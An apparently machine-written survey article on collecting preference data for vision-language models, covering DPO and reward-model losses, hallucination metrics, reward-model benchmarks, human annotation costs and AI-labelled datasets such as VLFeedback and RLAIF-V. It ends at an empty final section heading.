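# Preference data for vision-language models without human annotators: scarcity, distillation and self-generated pairs

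## Preference pairs, reward models and annotators

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and responds in text, for example to describe a photograph, read a chart or solve a problem that includes a diagram. Developers usually build one in three stages: long pre-training on images with text, training on example questions and answers, and alignment, in which the model learns which answers people prefer from comparisons between them. Collecting these comparisons from people is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to get them from other models, from text-only data, or from the way they construct the answers.

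A preference pair consists of an input and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the input is a photograph of two brown horses beside a red fence, with a request to describe it. The chosen caption gives the fence's color correctly, and the rejected one is identical except that it says "blue". Li, Fan and colleagues made such pairs by swapping a word in an existing caption. Nobody had to look at the photograph to label this pair, because the edited caption is wrong if the original is right. The annotator is whoever or whatever supplies the label, which can be a person, another model or, as here, a rule.

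An ordinary preference label records only which of two responses is better. If two long captions differ in twenty places, the label doesn't show which difference decided the preference. Fine-grained preference data mark the sentence, claim or quality dimension that makes a response better. In the horse pair, the edit itself shows where the deciding difference is.

### From a pair to a loss

One way to use the pair is to train a reward model, a model that scores or compares responses. Suppose it gives each caption a number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, turns the two numbers into a probability that the chosen response wins: σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

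−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the red-fence caption scores 2.0 and the blue-fence caption 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. With the scores swapped the loss would be 1.70, and with equal scores 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. This is why, as Li, Fan and colleagues point out, a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. The formula also doesn't account for the annotator's doubt, so a pair that the annotator almost labelled the other way gets the same weight as a clear one like the horse pair.

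The model whose answers are to improve is the policy. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting away from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises

−log σ( β log [πθ(chosen) / πref(chosen)] − β log [πθ(rejected) / πref(rejected)] ).

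πθ(chosen) is the probability that the policy, with trainable weights θ, assigns to the chosen response given the image and question. πref(chosen) is the probability that a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy before preference training, assigns to the same response. πθ(rejected) and πref(rejected) are defined the same way for the rejected response. β is a positive number that controls how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference model, and σ is the function defined earlier.

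The formula follows from the penalised reinforcement-learning problem, whose optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(πθ/πref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and β log(πθ/πref) can replace the reward.

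At the start of training the policy equals the reference and the loss is 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of the red-fence caption and halves that of the blue one, the loss falls to 0.22 with β at 1, but only to 0.63 with β at 0.1. A small β therefore holds the policy less tightly to the reference, because the policy has to move much further to reach the same loss. Since the loss depends on a ratio, it can drop while both captions become less likely, as long as the wrong one's probability falls faster.

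Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference training and needs no pairs. The developer trains the model to reproduce one good response. SFT on the red-fence caption makes "red" more likely at that spot and every other word less likely, while preference training targets "blue" in particular. Rafailov and colleagues also give a practical reason for using comparisons, which is that people often find it easier to judge two responses than to write an expert one.

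### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A scalar reward model outputs a number. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built theirs in the standard way, by replacing the final layer of a VLM, which predicts words, with a linear layer that converts the model's internal state into one score. They trained it with a Bradley-Terry loss and included the image and question in the input.

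A generative reward model, or judge, keeps its word-predicting layer and outputs its verdict as text. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version. The input contains an instruction, the image, the question and both responses, and training raises the probability of the letter, A or B, that matches the preference label. Newer judges generate reasoning before the letter.

Any VLM can act as a judge when prompted, and people can check its written reasoning. Judges take more compute to run than scalar reward models, and their choice can depend on which response comes first, so evaluators run each pair several times in shuffled or reversed order. A scalar model avoids this order effect because it scores each response separately.

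### Hallucination, CHAIR and best-of-N selection

A VLM hallucinates when it states something that the image does not support. The blue fence is a hallucination of colour. Mentioning a dog beside the horses when the photograph has none would be an object hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides object hallucinations into objects that are definitely wrong and objects whose presence can't be verified from the image.

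*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach et al., 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the usual measure of object hallucination. It compares the objects a caption names with those recorded in the image's object labels and human reference captions in the MSCOCO dataset. CHAIR has two versions, and lower scores are better on both. CHAIRi is the share of named objects that are absent from the image. CHAIRs was originally the share of sentences that name at least one absent object. For example, if four one-sentence captions name ten objects in total, and one caption contains the only two absent objects, CHAIRi is 0.20 and CHAIRs is 0.25.

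Current papers often compute CHAIRs per caption instead. In *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), the prompt asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the whole caption counts as hallucinated if it mentions even one object that isn't in the image. Longer captions have more chances to fail this test, so a model can improve its score by writing less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) guards against this by also reporting recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. CHAIR also checks only whether the mentioned objects are present, so it would pass the blue-fence caption, since the image contains both horses and a fence.

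A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N candidate responses and the reward model picks one. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, had a 7-billion-parameter VLM write eight answers to each question of MMMU-Pro, a college-level exam benchmark. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5% when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose among the eight. Selection cannot help when all eight answers are wrong.

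### Four benchmarks for reward models

To test a reward model, researchers run it on pairs whose better response they already know and count how often it picks that response. Random guessing is right 50% of the time on average. Four benchmarks are common in this field, and their labels come from quite different sources.

For *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 4,414 images with instructions from 14 datasets and had six VLMs respond to them. Six of the researchers labelled the responses. The benchmark has three tasks: scoring one response from 1 to 5, comparing two with a tie allowed, and ranking several. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, agreed with the human choice in 63.6% of comparisons with ties included and 77.3% without them.

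VL-RewardBench is smaller and deliberately harder, with 1,250 pairs. For general requests and hallucination, Li, Wei and colleagues started from existing preference datasets, whose labels came from people, from models or from deliberate corruption of a good answer. They kept only pairs that four small VLMs all misjudged, then checked the labels by hand, which cut 3,785 pairs to 932. For the other 318 pairs, which concern reasoning, commercial models wrote the responses, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and the researchers verified them against the known answers. The selection explains some surprisingly low scores. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, gets 28.3% overall, far below the 50% expected by chance, but it was one of the four filtering models, so pairs were picked partly because it had misjudged them.

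*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is broader, with 5,211 pairs on general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. Three hired experts judged each item with long answers. For coding, safety and visual questions, the labels come from ground truth in older datasets, and the rejected response may be only a wrong option or number. Those categories hold 2,790 pairs by the published counts, so slightly over half of the pairs in this "expert-annotated" benchmark were not labelled by the hired experts. This is not a defect when the answer is a matter of fact, but it makes the benchmark less of a test of human taste than its name suggests.

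*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers models that produce images as well as text. It has 1,000 pairs in each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, writing text interleaved with images, and reasoning about images. Only the reasoning task resembles the setting of a VLM that answers questions in text. For the first three tasks, the researchers used nine model judges to filter out easy pairs. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, and the researchers dropped pairs with widely scattered ratings or an average near the middle. For reasoning, three annotators checked individual responses, and a response could serve as the chosen one only if its answer was correct and all three found no major error in the reasoning.

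### Why one judge has two accuracies

Benchmarks with several categories allow two averages. Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs judged correctly. Macro accuracy is the plain mean of the category accuracies, whatever the size of each category. The scores that Li, Wei and colleagues published for GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench show how far the two can part:

| Category | Pairs | Share of pairs | GPT-4o accuracy (%) |
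|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 183 | 14.7% | 49.1 |
| Hallucination | 749 | 59.9% | 67.6 |
| Reasoning | 318 | 25.4% | 70.5 |
| Macro accuracy | | | 62.4 |
| Overall accuracy | | | 65.8 |

GPT-4o does worst on general requests, which make up a seventh of the pairs but a third of the macro average, so its macro accuracy is lower than its overall accuracy. (Weighting the categories by their counts gives 65.6, while the paper's abstract reports 65.4 and does not explain the small difference.) Macro accuracy can also be higher than overall accuracy. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reports a scalar reward model with the same overall accuracy as GPT-4o, 65.8, but a macro accuracy of 70.0, which is 7.6 points above GPT-4o's.

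Li, Wei and colleagues sensibly recommend the macro average because the category sizes largely reflect which pairs survived filtering. But many papers head a column "Avg." without saying which average it is. On Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues report an overall score of 71.5% for GPT-4o, while Wang, Huo and colleagues report 74.9%. The higher figure is a mean over four groups of categories. Its safety score also matches GPT-4o's score on the bias pairs alone; a licence kept the toxicity pairs out of the public release. Comparing a new model with the wrong figure could make it look about three points better or worse relative to GPT-4o.

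### What "without human annotation" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims of very different strength.

The weakest sense of "without human annotators" is that nobody collected new preference labels. Wang, Huo and colleagues make this claim for a judge that needs no additional multimodal preference annotations. That may be all that matters to someone planning a budget, but training the judge still depends on existing labels, which include 400,000 text preferences and a limited set of multimodal ones.

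A stronger claim is that no preference labels were used at any stage. This is hard to support when the annotator is a model, because VLMs commonly go through preference alignment and their judgments therefore indirectly reflect earlier human choices. Li, Fan and colleagues come closer, since their training labels follow from the caption edits, but they used a labelled benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, to choose which layer of the underlying VLM the reward model reads.

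The strongest claim is that the data contain no human-written text, including captions, questions and reference answers. The horse pair does not meet this standard, because its chosen response is a web caption that the method relies on being correct. If the claim also covered the text a model learned language from, no VLM could meet it, because VLMs learn language from human writing. The claim therefore makes sense only for the preference data themselves. A model would have to write the questions and both responses, and the method would have to determine which response is better without relying on human-written text.

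## Why fine-grained preferences about images are scarce

Papers on this subject usually start from the claim that there is too little data. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, call the scarcity of high-quality, fine-grained preference data the primary challenge in reward modelling for VLMs, but they do not measure it. People have labelled several public datasets, and the work each one took gives a fair idea of which kinds of label are hard to get.

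### One response labelled at three levels of detail

A model might describe the earlier photograph of two brown horses beside a red fence this way: "Two brown horses stand beside a blue fence while a dog lies in the grass. The scene feels peaceful." The photograph contains no dog. Another model might write only, "Two horses are near a fence," which is correct but tells the user very little.

The cheapest label to collect is a single judgment of the whole response. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers which of two responses had fewer hallucinations and, only if the two tied, which was more helpful. Under that rule, the short description wins, and an annotator could decide in seconds. But the label doesn't record the reason for the choice, so a model trained on this pair could just as well learn to avoid the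 word "peaceful" or to write less.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain the problem by dividing the difference between two responses into three parts: the behaviour people actually prefer, superficial features that happen to accompany it in the data, and random variation in wording. A verdict on which response is better doesn't separate these parts, so they asked annotators to correct responses instead of ranking them. In the horse description, an annotator would change "blue" to "red", delete the dog and leave the rest alone. The corrected text becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one, so the two differ only where the original was wrong. The annotator has to find every error and work out what the photograph shows instead, but the resulting pair gives the model the location of each error and the right answer.

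Marking errors without correcting them is cheaper. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had annotators label segments of a description as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. The blue fence and the dog would count as inaccurate, and the remark about peacefulness as analysis, which is interpretation that the image can't settle. As Yu and colleagues point out, such labels mark "blue" as wrong but don't supply "red" as the correction. When Gunjal and colleagues merged "analysis" with "accurate", their reward model gave very high scores to subjective remarks and so favoured responses with more of them. *HalLoc* (2025) labels single tokens and has 155,000 samples for training hallucination detectors.

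Segment labels can also change the training loss. In DPO, the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, and every token has the same weight. Yu and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average:

(1/N) × [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(corrected tokens) ],

where N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. They set γ to 5. If we treat words as tokens, one corrected word in a twenty-word description then carries 5/24 of the weight, or 21%, instead of 5%. The weighting itself made little difference. On a test of 146 responses, 55.5% contained hallucinations with it and 57.5% with ordinary DPO, a gap of about three responses.

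The third level is a separate score for each dimension. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had annotators score each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, write down their reasons, and then rank the responses overall. The longer horse description might score well on helpfulness and badly on faithfulness. These scores show the learner which quality made a response lose the comparison, and developers can give more weight to the qualities they care about most. The scores don't locate the error, so the written reason has to do that. Annotators therefore have to judge every response several times and write explanations.

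Zhang and colleagues tested whether the annotators' reasons were worth collecting by training reward models with and without them. A question counted as correct only if the model ordered all its response pairs correctly. Training on pairs alone gave about 50% accuracy, and teaching the model to write the annotators' reasons before scoring added 5%. The reasons were accurate but too terse to teach the model much, so the researchers expanded them with GPT-4o, and training on the expanded versions raised the gain to 17%. Accuracy reached about 90% when the model was given the human reasons at test time, but those reasons largely reveal the ranking. The test set was also small, at 170 pairs.

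### What people have labelled so far

| Set | Size | What annotators recorded | Published cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-HalDetect (2023) | 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 images | Accuracy of each segment | 10 trained annotators |
| LLaVA-RLHF (2023) | 10,000 comparisons | The better response | $3,000 |
| RLHF-V (2023) | 1,400 responses | Corrections of wrong segments | 2.65 corrected segments per response |
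| MM-RLHF (2025) | 120,000 comparisons from 30,000 questions | Scores, reasons and rankings | Over 50 annotators and 8 experts for two months |

The first three sets are dated, since they record the mistakes of models that nobody would deploy today. For M-HalDetect, Gunjal and colleagues had InstructBLIP, an early VLM, describe each image four times. Annotators first had to pass a training course with at least 85% accuracy. They could skip words when a sentence had too many segments, and unmarked words counted as accurate, so the set probably misses some errors. It contains no preference pairs, so the researchers trained on it by treating accurate segments as preferred and inaccurate ones as dispreferred within the same response.

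Of the four, only LLaVA-RLHF has a published price, which works out at 30 cents per comparison. Sun and colleagues considered the cost relatively low. They took 10,000 held-out conversations about images and had their own model write new versions of the last reply for comparison. The reward model they trained on these comparisons sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's responses, so they also gave it human-written captions of the image.

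The RLHF-V corrections cover responses averaging 64 words from a VLM called Muffin. (*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists 5,700 examples for the same project, which may refer to a later release.) Yu and colleagues report that 200 corrections lowered hallucination about as much as 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons. This is the best available evidence that detail can replace quantity, but the source of the responses also differed. The corrections addressed mistakes made by Muffin, the model being trained, while the comparisons used another model's responses.

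The corrections also account for only part of the final improvement. The share of Muffin's responses with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, but fine-tuning on VQAv2, an older set of short questions about images with human answers, lowered it to 65.1% without any corrections. VQAv2 didn't reduce hallucinated objects at all, so the paper's headline reduction of 34.8%, which is based on that measure, does seem to come from the corrections.

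MM-RLHF is much larger and broader. Zhang and colleagues grouped 10 million examples by image similarity and sampled about 30,000 questions, including about 4,200 on video and 2,000 on safety. Four strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the image questions. Because a ranking of four responses yields up to six pairs, the 30,000 questions produced 120,000 comparisons, which are therefore not all independent judgments. When all the responses were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they deliberately added errors to one.

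MM-RLHF has more labels than Yu and colleagues' set of corrections, but it reduced hallucination less. On a test of object hallucination in detailed descriptions, training a 7-billion-parameter VLM on MM-RLHF lowered the share of responses that mention an absent object from 44.0% to 41.7%. On the same kind of test, Yu and colleagues lowered Muffin's share from 50.5% to 12.2%. Muffin was a weaker model with more room to improve, and MM-RLHF had many other aims (its largest gains were in conversation and safety). Still, a small set of corrections looks like the better choice for someone whose main problem is hallucination.

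### How much more text has

Preferences about text, by contrast, are plentiful. Wang, Huo and colleagues took their 400,000 text preferences from a public set of about a million that Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) had released in *GRAM-R²* for training text reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pooled 40 million text pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

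These totals exaggerate the difference in human effort. Liu and colleagues used human annotators only in a first stage, which produced about a million pairs, and language models labelled much of the data even then. Models alone checked the rest. A fairer comparison counts only human labels. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a standard set of crowdworkers' preferences about text, has 70,781 training pairs after *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) removes samples longer than 512 tokens. Another well-known set, from the Chatbot Arena website, has 33,000. MM-RLHF has more pairs than either.

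Detailed preference data is scarce for text too. Wang, Mu and colleagues had reasons for only about 40,500 examples, so they trained a model on those to write reasons for the million that had none. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) describes public preference data for text as relatively scarce and cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference labels for Llama 2. So part of the scarcity that VLM papers attribute to images applies to human preference data in general. Text still has far more preference data in total, mostly because of model-generated labels and years of pooling datasets.

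### Which explanations have evidence behind them

The most common explanation is that these preferences are expensive to collect, because somebody has to check every claim against the image. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators spent an average of more than eight minutes on each image question with long responses. At that rate, one pass through the 9,575 such questions takes nearly 1,300 hours. In that time, annotators gave each of several responses three scores, ranked the responses and wrote down their reasons. Nobody timed the same work on text, so the figure doesn't show how much of the time was due to the image.

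The price of LLaVA-RLHF suggests that the level of detail matters more. At 30 cents each, 120,000 plain verdicts would cost $36,000, far less than the estimate for Llama 2. Careful verdicts on today's better responses would surely cost more, but Wang, Huo and colleagues give no figure when they call large-scale annotation of multimodal preferences prohibitively expensive. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the narrower claim that segment-level correction raises costs and limits scale. This is more plausible because a corrector can't stop at the first decisive error, but the paper gives no figure either.

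There is less evidence on disagreement between annotators. Yu and colleagues write that annotators usually can't agree on an overall ranking when each response has its own strengths and flaws, and they give this as a main reason for collecting corrections. The claim is believable: in the horse example, a reader who values detail might forgive a wrong fence colour. But they publish no agreement rate for rankings or corrections, so their work doesn't show how often annotators disagree or how much corrections reduce disagreement.

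The variety of possible errors is better documented. In the RLHF-V corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes such as colour, 5.3% actions and the rest other things. An annotator who looks only for objects that aren't in the image would therefore miss more than half of the errors. Many of the wrong objects are also plausible. Yu and colleagues measured how often models invented ten common living-room objects, such as chairs and remotes. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, did so in 25.2% of responses across all the test images but in 41.8% when the image showed a living room. A quick reader could easily miss such an error. Nobody has measured here whether the stronger claim holds, that errors multiply as images become more detailed.

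Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, add that labels become obsolete as models improve. They don't measure this, but older experiments tested a related question, whether labels made for one model help another. Gunjal and colleagues trained a reward model on InstructBLIP's mistakes and used it to select among other models' responses, which cut hallucination by 57% in mPLUG-Owl but only 15% in LLaVA. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to LLaVA using corrections of Muffin's responses, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by 5.9% in relative terms, against about a quarter for Muffin. Labels evidently can lose much of their value when used on a model other than the one whose mistakes they describe. These experiments don't show whether labels lose value steadily over time, and a general lesson such as "don't mention objects you can't see"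 could stay useful longer than the specific examples it was learned from.

The claim that specialist images need expert annotators rests mainly on common sense. A crowdworker can see that a fence is red but probably can't tell whether a description of an X-ray is correct. MM-RLHF includes medical images, but the eight experts who supervised the work specialized in multimodal research. It would be useful to have lay annotators and doctors label the same medical responses, then compare their verdicts and corrections, but none of the four datasets above includes such a test.

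### How ByteDance collects preferences

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how a large developer handles these problems. The company's best internal models write several responses to prompts that cover all general visual abilities evenly. Filters then remove responses that are too similar in wording or meaning and balance the lengths of the rest. Annotators compare the remaining responses on a five-point scale and highlight and explain problems such as hallucinations, so a single task produces both a preference and more detailed labels.

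Annotators also choose the response that would need the least editing to correct or improve. ByteDance Seed includes this step because a handful of sampled responses offers limited variety. The step is also useful when none of the responses is good, because it identifies the one that is easiest to fix. Similarly, for supervised fine-tuning data, people checked and repaired responses written by a model, which the team found much more efficient than direct human annotation.

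To save more time, the latest reward model fills in a ranking before the annotator starts. ByteDance Seed says this makes annotation faster and evaluations more consistent and objective, but reports no figures. The consistency may instead come from annotators accepting the suggested ranking when they are unsure. The reward model's errors would then be recorded as human labels and used to train its successor. Having some annotators rank the same responses without the suggestion would show how large this effect is.

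The team also revises its guidelines and training data as its standards for a good response change, so labels can go out of date even when the responses don't.

A second source of pairs needs no human preference labels. The team collects prompts with known answers, tells the model to use a set format such as "Final Answer:", and samples several responses to each. An existing VLM checks the responses against the known answer, which is far easier than judging a free-form description. Correct responses in the right format rank highest, then incorrect ones in the right format, then incorrect ones in the wrong format. The ranking covers only correctness and format, so it can't teach a reward model which of two correct explanations is clearer. The team prefers this approach to inserting errors into good responses because it doubts that reward models trained on edited responses generalise.

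ByteDance Seed does not disclose what the annotation cost or how many preference pairs it collected by either route, so readers can't tell how much of the reward model's training data came from people.

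## Taking labels from another model

The obvious substitute for a human annotator is a capable VLM. A developer shows it the photograph of the horses with two descriptions, asks which is better, and trains another model on its answers as if they came from people. This is called direct distillation because the second model is trained to reproduce the first model's preferences unchanged. Researchers working on text usually call it reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

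*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the change statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does. The training loss stays the same, so the learner moves towards the labeller's preferences, including its mistakes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. Random mistakes by many crowdworkers partly cancel out in a large dataset, but if one model always overlooks fence colours, another hundred thousand of its labels will have the same gap.

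### The procedure and its choices

Building a preference dataset starts with choosing images and questions. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) took 80,258 instructions from nine existing datasets that cover photographs, documents, medical images and more. Besides covering many subjects, the questions have to draw out responses that differ. Few of Silkie's instructions invited harmful content, so most responses got high marks for ethics and the data provided little information about safety. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) selects for differences directly by having four VLMs answer each question and keeping only the questions on which they disagree. This concentrates labelling on hard questions, though some of them will be merely ambiguous.

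The responses can come from several models or from the model being trained. Responses from several models contain many kinds of mistakes and differ widely in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. But each model has its own style, and the trained model may copy the style of the winners instead of their accuracy. Using the trained model's own responses avoids this problem and captures the mistakes it makes, but these responses tend to be closer in quality and so are harder to rank. Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, took this second approach, sampling four answers per question from LLaVA-1.5-13B, the model they wanted to improve.

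A labeller can score each response separately (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise). Scoring four responses takes four calls and gives up to six pairs, while comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve calls. But scores often tie, and a small gap may be noise. Li, Lin and Pei therefore required the chosen response to lead by at least two points in total. Neither format is always more accurate. Li, Wei and colleagues tested a pointwise and a pairwise version of a trained judge on VL-RewardBench. The pointwise version got 52.9% right and the pairwise version 47.4%, but the pairwise version did better on reasoning.

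Developers can also ask the judging model to give reasons for its verdicts. These reasons can be used to train another judge, but asking for them doesn't reliably improve the verdicts. Yu, Hong and colleagues tested a prompt to reason step by step on five benchmarks. It lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open VLM, from 71.7% to 69.2%, but raised the average for a related 32-billion-parameter model from 73.9% to 74.5%.

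The final step is to train on the labels, with DPO or through a reward model. An alternative is to train the learner to imitate the stronger model's answers. Li, Lin and Pei compared DPO with imitation on about 5,000 questions, using Google's Gemini as the stronger model. Fine-tuning on Gemini's answers lowered LLaVA's score on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended visual questions, from 73.1 to 63.7. DPO on Gemini's ratings of LLaVA's own answers raised it to 79.1. This comparison is somewhat biased towards DPO, because the researchers tuned its settings on LLaVA-Bench. But the same pattern appeared on MT-Bench, a text benchmark, where imitation lowered the score from 5.99 to 5.01 and DPO raised it to 6.73.

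### VLFeedback and Silkie

VLFeedback, a dataset by Li, Xie and colleagues, was an early large example of the method. Four models, picked at random from a pool of twelve, responded to each instruction. GPT-4V then scored every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and explained its scores. The researchers ranked the responses by their average score, turned the ranking into pairs and dropped ties. They trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open VLM, on the pairs with DPO and named the resulting model Silkie.

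Averaging the three scores lost much of their detail. Suppose GPT-4V gives the long horse description, with its blue fence and invented dog, 5 for helpfulness, 2 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and gives the short correct one 3, 4 and 5. Both average 4, so the pair is discarded despite the difference in faithfulness. The helpfulness and faithfulness scores may not have been very independent either. Their distributions were similar, and Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that how helpful a response seemed influenced its faithfulness score.

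Silkie still improved on the original model. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, its perception score rose from 1,440.5 to 1,539.6 and its cognition score from 362.5 to 397.1. Tests of two simpler rules show that the labels captured more than a response's length or which model wrote it. Always preferring the longest response made the model worse on all four measures, while always preferring GPT-4V's raised perception only to 1,460.9 and lowered cognition.

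The researchers also compared 1,400 of their pairs with the RLHF-V corrections described earlier. The human corrections reduced hallucination more but hurt cognition and general performance, while GPT-4V's labels improved perception and general performance and left hallucination about the same. This fits the narrow aim of the corrections and means neither source is a full substitute for the other.

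Three people judged 100 of the comparisons to check GPT-4V's labels, and they agreed with the labels 83.1% of the time on average. With a sample this small, the true rate could be about seven points higher or lower.

### LLaVA-Critic

VLFeedback depends on a commercial model for every label. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained an open model to judge responses, so that developers could produce later labels without paying for GPT-4o. The training data contains 113,000 examples based on 46,000 images. About 72,800 contain a single response with a score and a reason from GPT-4o. The other 40,100 are pairs, 25,000 of them from VLFeedback (including 5,000 ties) and 15,100 from the human-labelled LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V sets. The method required no new human labels, but more than a third of the pairs use existing ones. GPT-4o also wrote reasons for the pairs after seeing the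 verdicts, so these reasons may not reflect how anyone reached those verdicts.

To improve a policy with the finished judge, Xiong and colleagues sample K responses to a question and have the judge compare each pair in both orders, which takes K(K − 1) comparisons. A response's total is the sum of its own scores minus the sum of the other responses' scores when compared with it. If the judge always adds the same bonus to whichever response comes second, that bonus enters both sums equally often and cancels. The responses with the highest and lowest totals form a DPO pair. After training on these pairs, the policy generates new responses and the process repeats.

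Xiong and colleagues report that this feedback worked better than feedback from LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, which learned from human comparisons. They also cite the correlation between LLaVA-Critic's scores and GPT-4o's as evidence, but that correlation can't reveal mistakes that both models make. VL-RewardBench is a better check because people verified its labels. On that benchmark, the training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.7 points for the pointwise version and 9.2 for the pairwise one, but only to the roughly 50% given above.

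### RLAIF-V

Open models are poor at giving a long response one overall score. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, made the task easier by splitting it up. A language model first breaks the response into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions. For the long horse description, it would drop the remark about peacefulness and keep claims such as "the fence is blue" and "a dog lies in the grass". It then turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Is the fence blue?", and the labeller answers while looking at the image. A claim counts as wrong if the labeller gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The response's score is

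S = −(number of wrong claims),

so the long description gets −2 and the short one, "Two horses are near a fence", gets 0. The researchers make pairs from responses with different scores and keep at most two per question.

Because this score gives no credit for detail, it favours responses that say less. To limit the problem, Yu, Zhang and colleagues drop pairs whose chosen response is too short, until the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses differ by less than one word. An individual pair can still favour the shorter response.

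The researchers also sample all the candidates from one model, changing only the random seed. The two responses in a pair therefore have a similar style, so the preference between them is more likely to depend on accuracy. In a test on the questions from RLHF-V, a model trained on such pairs mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 10.1% of its responses. When the researchers replaced the chosen responses with human-written ones, the figure was 25.7%. They suspect that the human text introduced superficial patterns that were easier to learn than accuracy.

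Only one of the project's two main experiments used a labeller no stronger than the learner, although the project is known for this approach. In that experiment, OmniLMM labelled its own responses. In the other, the smaller learner, LLaVA 1.5, had its responses labelled by LLaVA-NeXT, which has nearly five times as many parameters. The table shows the share of responses with hallucinations before and after training.

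| Learner | Labeller | Object hallucination (%) | Any hallucination, checked by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 54.5 → 10.5 | 67.1 → 44.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B | Itself | 19.4 → 4.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 |
| GPT-4V, for comparison | | 13.6 | 45.9 |

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* notes that some research suggests gains from AI feedback come largely from using a much stronger model as the critic. That can't explain the OmniLMM result, because OmniLMM improved by training on its own labels. LLaVA 1.5 even ended up hallucinating objects less often than its labeller, whose rate was 12.6%. A plausible reason is that checking one claim is easier than writing a long description without a mistake.

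The paper's title claims "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness", and the claim covers only trustworthiness. On the researchers' own benchmark, the trained OmniLMM's responses beat GPT-4V's 58.1% of the time on trustworthiness but only 28.3% overall.

People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made by splitting responses into claims, against 66.7% when the same labeller gave overall scores. Training on the overall scores barely reduced LLaVA 1.5's object hallucination, from 54.5% to 53.1%, while training on the claim-based labels reduced it to 20.6% in the same test. With OmniLMM as a smaller labeller, agreement was 90.0% and hallucination fell only to 33.0%, so a stronger labeller still helps. These agreement rates count ties as agreement, which makes them look better than Silkie's 83.1%. VLFeedback gets 92.3% when measured the same way.

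Checking every claim takes time. For LLaVA 1.5, Yu, Zhang and colleagues spent 48 hours collecting data and 6 hours training the model, using the same eight GPUs.

### Finer labels in 2026

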